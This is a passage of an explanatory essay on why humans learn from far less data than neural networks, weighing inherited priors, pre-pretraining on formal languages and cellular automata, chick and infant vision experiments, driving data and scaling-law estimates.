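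Critics dispute even the tenfold gain. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that the procedure gives the network a favourable starting point, not a true prior, which would keep guiding it throughout training. When they trained the networks for longer, performance on new strings got worse. They also object that the original score counts only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network had a perfect score but could judge where a string should end only if it had no more than 38 As. That is well beyond the 16 in its training data, but the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any length. Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*,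 argues that the simulations don't support rapid learning of English at all.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) offers a different account of what the network acquires. They found that preparing a network on a single formal language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, provided the one language required a useful mechanism such as a counter. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't form counters. If this account is right, the useful part of the inheritance may be quite small, which makes it more plausible that something similar could fit in a genome. However, the experiments passed on every starting connection strength, so they did not test whether a smaller inheritance would be enough.

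### Training on cellular automata first

Lee, Han and colleagues tried a prior that contains no language in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change step by step according to one local rule. Theirs was a 12 by 12 grid in which each cell had ten possible states, and a small random neural network supplied a new rule for each sequence. A language model had to infer the rule from earlier steps to predict the next one. The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of these sequences before ordinary pretraining on text.

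The prepared models reached the final perplexity of unprepared ones 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, counting the automaton tokens, and ended with perplexity 4 to 6% lower. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of text. With a 1.6-fold speed-up, it would need only about 61 billion to match the unprepared model, so 164 million automaton tokens would replace about 37 billion tokens of text. Unlike the CIFAR-10 head start, this would be a large net saving.

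But the benefit of automaton training may depend on a poor choice of starting values. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found that automaton training improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the spread of the random numbers that initially represent each token from 1 to 0.02. That change alone improved the model without automaton training by 9.0%, and automaton training no longer gave any advantage. They didn't readjust the amount of automaton training for the new setting, so this comparison doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

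The shuffled MNIST network from the bottleneck experiments supports the same conclusion. It started at chance but learned much faster than a network with ordinary random connection strengths, so the sizes of the strengths must have helped even without the wiring. A genome could easily encode a few such settings. But engineers can choose good starting values too, so such settings can't explain much of the advantage people still have over well-designed models.

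Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when text was scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, comparable to what a person hears while growing up, models did better if they had first been trained on automata or nested brackets, even compared with models given the best starting values. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. It also required extra computation. When total computation was equal, training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of text gave better predictions than using part of the computation for synthetic data. The models also lost their skill at the synthetic tasks once training switched to text.

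### The savings and the gap

These savings are small compared with a gap of at least 50,000-fold. Even if the tenfold gain on formal languages applied fully to English, and the 1.6-fold gain from automata multiplied it, the total would be 16-fold, leaving a gap of more than 3,000-fold.

These results don't limit what evolution could have supplied, because the experiments tried only a handful of simple priors and none searched for a prior over anything like the 100 million generations in which animals have had brains. They suggest that a prior has to match the task. The preference for simple rules helped by a factor of about ten on languages built from such rules, but by a few per cent on English. To spare a child most of the work of learning a language, an inherited prior would have to capture something about human language, or about the world people talk about, that is missing from counters,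 brackets and random automata.

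## How much of the human advantage do inherited priors explain?

Experiments on people and animals can test for the priors that those artificial networks lacked. One approach is to make people's priors useless and see how much more slowly they learn. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tried this with a video game.

### A game without familiar objects

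The player moves a figure across platforms and up ladders to fetch a key and open a door, while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. The researchers redrew the game to hide familiar cues but kept its layout and rules. Each version had 120 players, who were not told the goal.

| Cue hidden from the players | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| What each object is | 4.3 minutes |
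| Which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes |
| That things which look alike behave alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Which patches of the screen are objects at all | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these | 20 minutes |

The last figure may be too low, because many players gave up. To check that the redrawn games weren't just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a program that learned by trial and error on a smaller game. Hiding the cues did not significantly affect the program, except that it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. This was probably because it used a convolutional network, which has a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

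In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. New textures that hid some of the visual cues raised the number people needed to 6,500, which cut the ratio to about 600. In the main game, hiding all the visual cues slowed people elevenfold. If the same factor applied to the simpler game, people would still be about 120 times as efficient as the program. Some of that remaining advantage comes from prior knowledge rather than a better learning method, since the players still knew about gravity, arrow keys and how games usually work.

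The experiment shows that priors matter, but not whether people inherited or learned them. People have to learn that keys open doors. The most important prior in the game, that distinct objects are worth investigating, is a better candidate for inheritance, because infants seem to perceive objects as connected wholes by two months. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues note that this order roughly matches the importance of the priors in their game.

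*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers gave game-playing programs a basic understanding of objects and agents. The programs learned in a more human-like way with these priors than without them. But the researchers built the priors in, so the result doesn't show that children inherit them genetically.

Priors can also mislead people. In another of Dubey's games, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

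### Chicks raised with a single object

To separate inheritance from childhood experience, a researcher needs to control everything the learner has seen. Researchers can't do this with human infants, but they can with chicks, which walk on their first day. In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Young chicks imprint on such an object, meaning they become attached to it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object, even when it appeared from 11 unfamiliar angles.

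Wood concluded that newborn brains have built-in machinery for recognizing objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested whether a general-purpose network could learn the same skill from the same views. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a virtual chick moving around it. They then trained vision transformers, starting from random connection strengths, to give similar representations to images that appeared within 300 milliseconds of each other. A simple classifier used those representations to tell the two objects apart when they were shown from new angles. All but the smallest network matched or beat the chicks.

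The networks didn't need an unusual amount of data either. If a chick's brain learns from ten images a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it receives about 3 million images in its first week. The networks were trained on far fewer distinct images, although they went through them 100 times, for 8 million presentations in total.

If a generic learner matches an animal when both have the same experience, the animal's fast learning is no longer evidence that it inherited knowledge of objects. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore revised Wood's conclusion in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They now think chicks inherit a general ability to learn from how their view changes over time. This ability is still a prior, and the researchers built it into the networks through the 300-millisecond rule.

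The comparison also favoured the networks because their classifier trained on labelled images of both objects, while the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. The 2024 paper therefore added a test without labels. Three of the four transformer sizes still responded differently to the familiar object, though this is weaker evidence than matching the chicks' accuracy.

The same paper shows how built-in structure and learning can substitute for each other. On a task where guessing gives 50%, untrained convolutional networks scored 60% with 10 layers and 76% with 34 layers. Training raised the smaller network to 89% but improved the larger one by only about four points. An animal's final level of skill is therefore weak evidence of how much of it was innate.

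### Where the chicks did better

Machines did much worse when they had to choose their own movements. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised 312 simulated chicks that received rewards for encountering something new. All the real chicks imprinted and 87% recognized their object from new angles, compared with 37% and 5% of the simulated chicks. The simulated chicks had only a small visual network, which may explain part of the difference. They also lacked the drive to stay near a familiar object. A chick needs this drive both to learn about the object and to show that it has learned. The real chicks' advantage here may therefore come partly from an inherited goal.

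Another experiment suggests that chicks have firmer expectations about objects than their experience alone would produce. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised some chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. After thousands of these events, the chicks still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared. A learner that only fitted its experience should have searched behind the other screen. The group had only four chicks, but all four did this.

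Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation forms before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the embryo's retina, and like real objects they hold together and move along continuous paths. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on simulated retinal waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in the visual systems of newborn animals. The experiment didn't test whether the training also produced the expectation that hidden objects persist.

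If brains develop this way, the genome only has to specify a source of training data and a learning rule, not the finished circuit. A count of what an animal sees after birth would not include this training.

Both sides of the innate-or-learned debate described in *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) accept that genes provide priors. They disagree about whether those priors concern particular subjects, such as objects and numbers, or are general ways of learning.

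Early skills in human infants are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that the brains of two-month-olds already distinguish categories of things. But a baby who is awake for eight hours a day and sees ten images a second has seen about 17 million images by that age.

### Skills too recent to inherit

Selection acted on vision for hundreds of millions of years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts that evolution may have given people strong priors for seeing and moving. But in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he argues that it can't have done the same for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he thinks a better general learning method is the likelier explanation.

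One reply is that new skills reuse old abilities. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* attributes systems of core knowledge to infants, including number and geometry, and a programmer can also draw on language, planning and memory for places. This is plausible, but the more skills a prior helps with, such as algebra, programming and chess, the harder it is to tell apart from a better learning method.

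The learning method could also be inherited. Sutskever's argument rules out innate knowledge of calculus, but a general learning algorithm could have evolved long before anyone used it for calculus. He suggests that emotions could be part of such an algorithm. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever infers that emotions affect the brain's value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, in a way that evolution hardcoded. A learner with a good value function can correct a mistake before it sees the final result. However, this case is about decision-making, so it doesn't show how much data such a mechanism saves.

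Children inherit from their culture as well as their genome. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, emphasizes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. People can pass on much more of what they learn, so a child can learn in a few years a number system that took centuries to develop.

But culture reaches the child as speech, text and demonstration, so the human word count already includes much of it. Models train on the written part of the same culture. Culture therefore helps explain why a modern child knows more than an ancient one, but not why a child needs fewer words than a model. It could explain some of that difference if teaching, or language itself, has adapted to suit human learners.

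### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025). A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it couldn't do if it started by moving its muscles at random. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, so they use internet text to give a network a reasonable starting point for later training. Karpathy is comparing only the roles of the two processes, and he calls what training on human documents produces "ghosts" to distinguish it from the animals that evolution produces.

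In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rejects the comparison between evolution and pretraining partly because the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model's parameters. That is true, but the genome could still encode short rules such as convolution. Patel also concludes that evolution probably found good hyperparameters and loss functions, which are priors too.

His second objection is stronger, because it concerns what happens after pretraining. He writes that AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, it may try one task hundreds or thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice. If pretraining had given models what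 evolution gave humans, these differences should have mostly disappeared.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a pretrained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming interface after reading its documentation once. This ability, called in-context learning, counters the claim that models always need a lot of data to learn something new. But it doesn't change the model's connection strengths, so the model doesn't keep the skill for later conversations. It also depends on how close the new task is to what the model has already learned.

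Patel gives no measurement of how much more data a pretrained model needs than an educated person. The number of experts a company hires reflects how much data it is willing to pay for, which may be far more than the model needs. A direct test would be to teach people and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar skill from the same materials and record how well each performs after every example.

### Learning to drive

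Driving comes closest to such a comparison. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla need at least three to four orders of magnitude more data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of life count as training.

Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total driving time is about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, and Tesla's is about 3,600 times. Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless Waymo's billions of simulated miles count. Miles driven are only a rough guide to how much data the companies needed.

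In a comment on the post, Byrnes agrees that a teenager's earlier life should count. He still sees a gap, because no existing algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, since that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

The post's author blames much of the difficulty on hardware. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger network could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is less total experience than a teenager has, but hundreds of times as much driving.

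### Dividing up the gap

The LessWrong post argues that "evolution" is not a full explanation unless it specifies what the inherited information does. The post divides the human advantage among priors, sensory data, brain size and the ability to plan with a model of the world. All of these except sensory data could be partly inherited, so they may be compatible with the evolutionary explanation.

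The post estimates that a child's eyes send about 2.4×10^15 bits to the brain by the age of twelve. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6×10^14 bits at four bits per token, so the child receives about 15 times as much information. Much of the visual input is repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next.

Byrnes replies that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except on tasks that need the missing sense. He thinks, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data. If so, a blind child receives at most a hundredth as much data as a sighted one, which is less than a model gets from text. The post suggests that the other senses together might double the visual total, which would leave a blind child with plenty of data. The strength of Byrnes's argument therefore depends partly on how one counts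 the data from touch and body position. The evidence from blind people still shows that general intelligence doesn't require rich visual experience, which leaves more for priors or the learning method to explain.

Brain size probably explains only a small part of the gap. Larger networks need less data, and the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, gives an estimate of how much less. It predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

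L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. For a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With infinitely many parameters, the N term disappears, and the model could reach the same error with less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5-fold, which Patel rounds to ten. The post puts the brain at about 15 times the size of a leading model, counting one synapse as one parameter. By the same formula, that difference in size would reduce the data needed only about fourfold, while the gap is at least 50,000-fold. The saving can be larger for models that developers keep small and train on extra text. The law also describes only one family of networks, and a brain may not follow it.

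Planning with a world model has produced larger gains. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses its predictions to try out moves before making them. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15. But on Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000. The post attributes such failures mainly to missing priors.

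Byrnes thinks this comparison understates how much practice the program gets, because imagined moves are practice too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, trained on 40 million games. Even if it could have learned the rules from a hundred real games and imagined the rest, he would still count all 40 million. People can also rehearse in their heads, but they pay little attention to the world while doing it, so rehearsal replaces some experience instead of adding millions of games. Another commenter asked whether people might run these simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes found this implausible but didn't explain why in his reply.

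He expects the explanation to be an undiscovered kind of model-based learning. The genome would have to specify that algorithm, so it too would be an inherited advantage, but engineers might reproduce it without repeating evolution.
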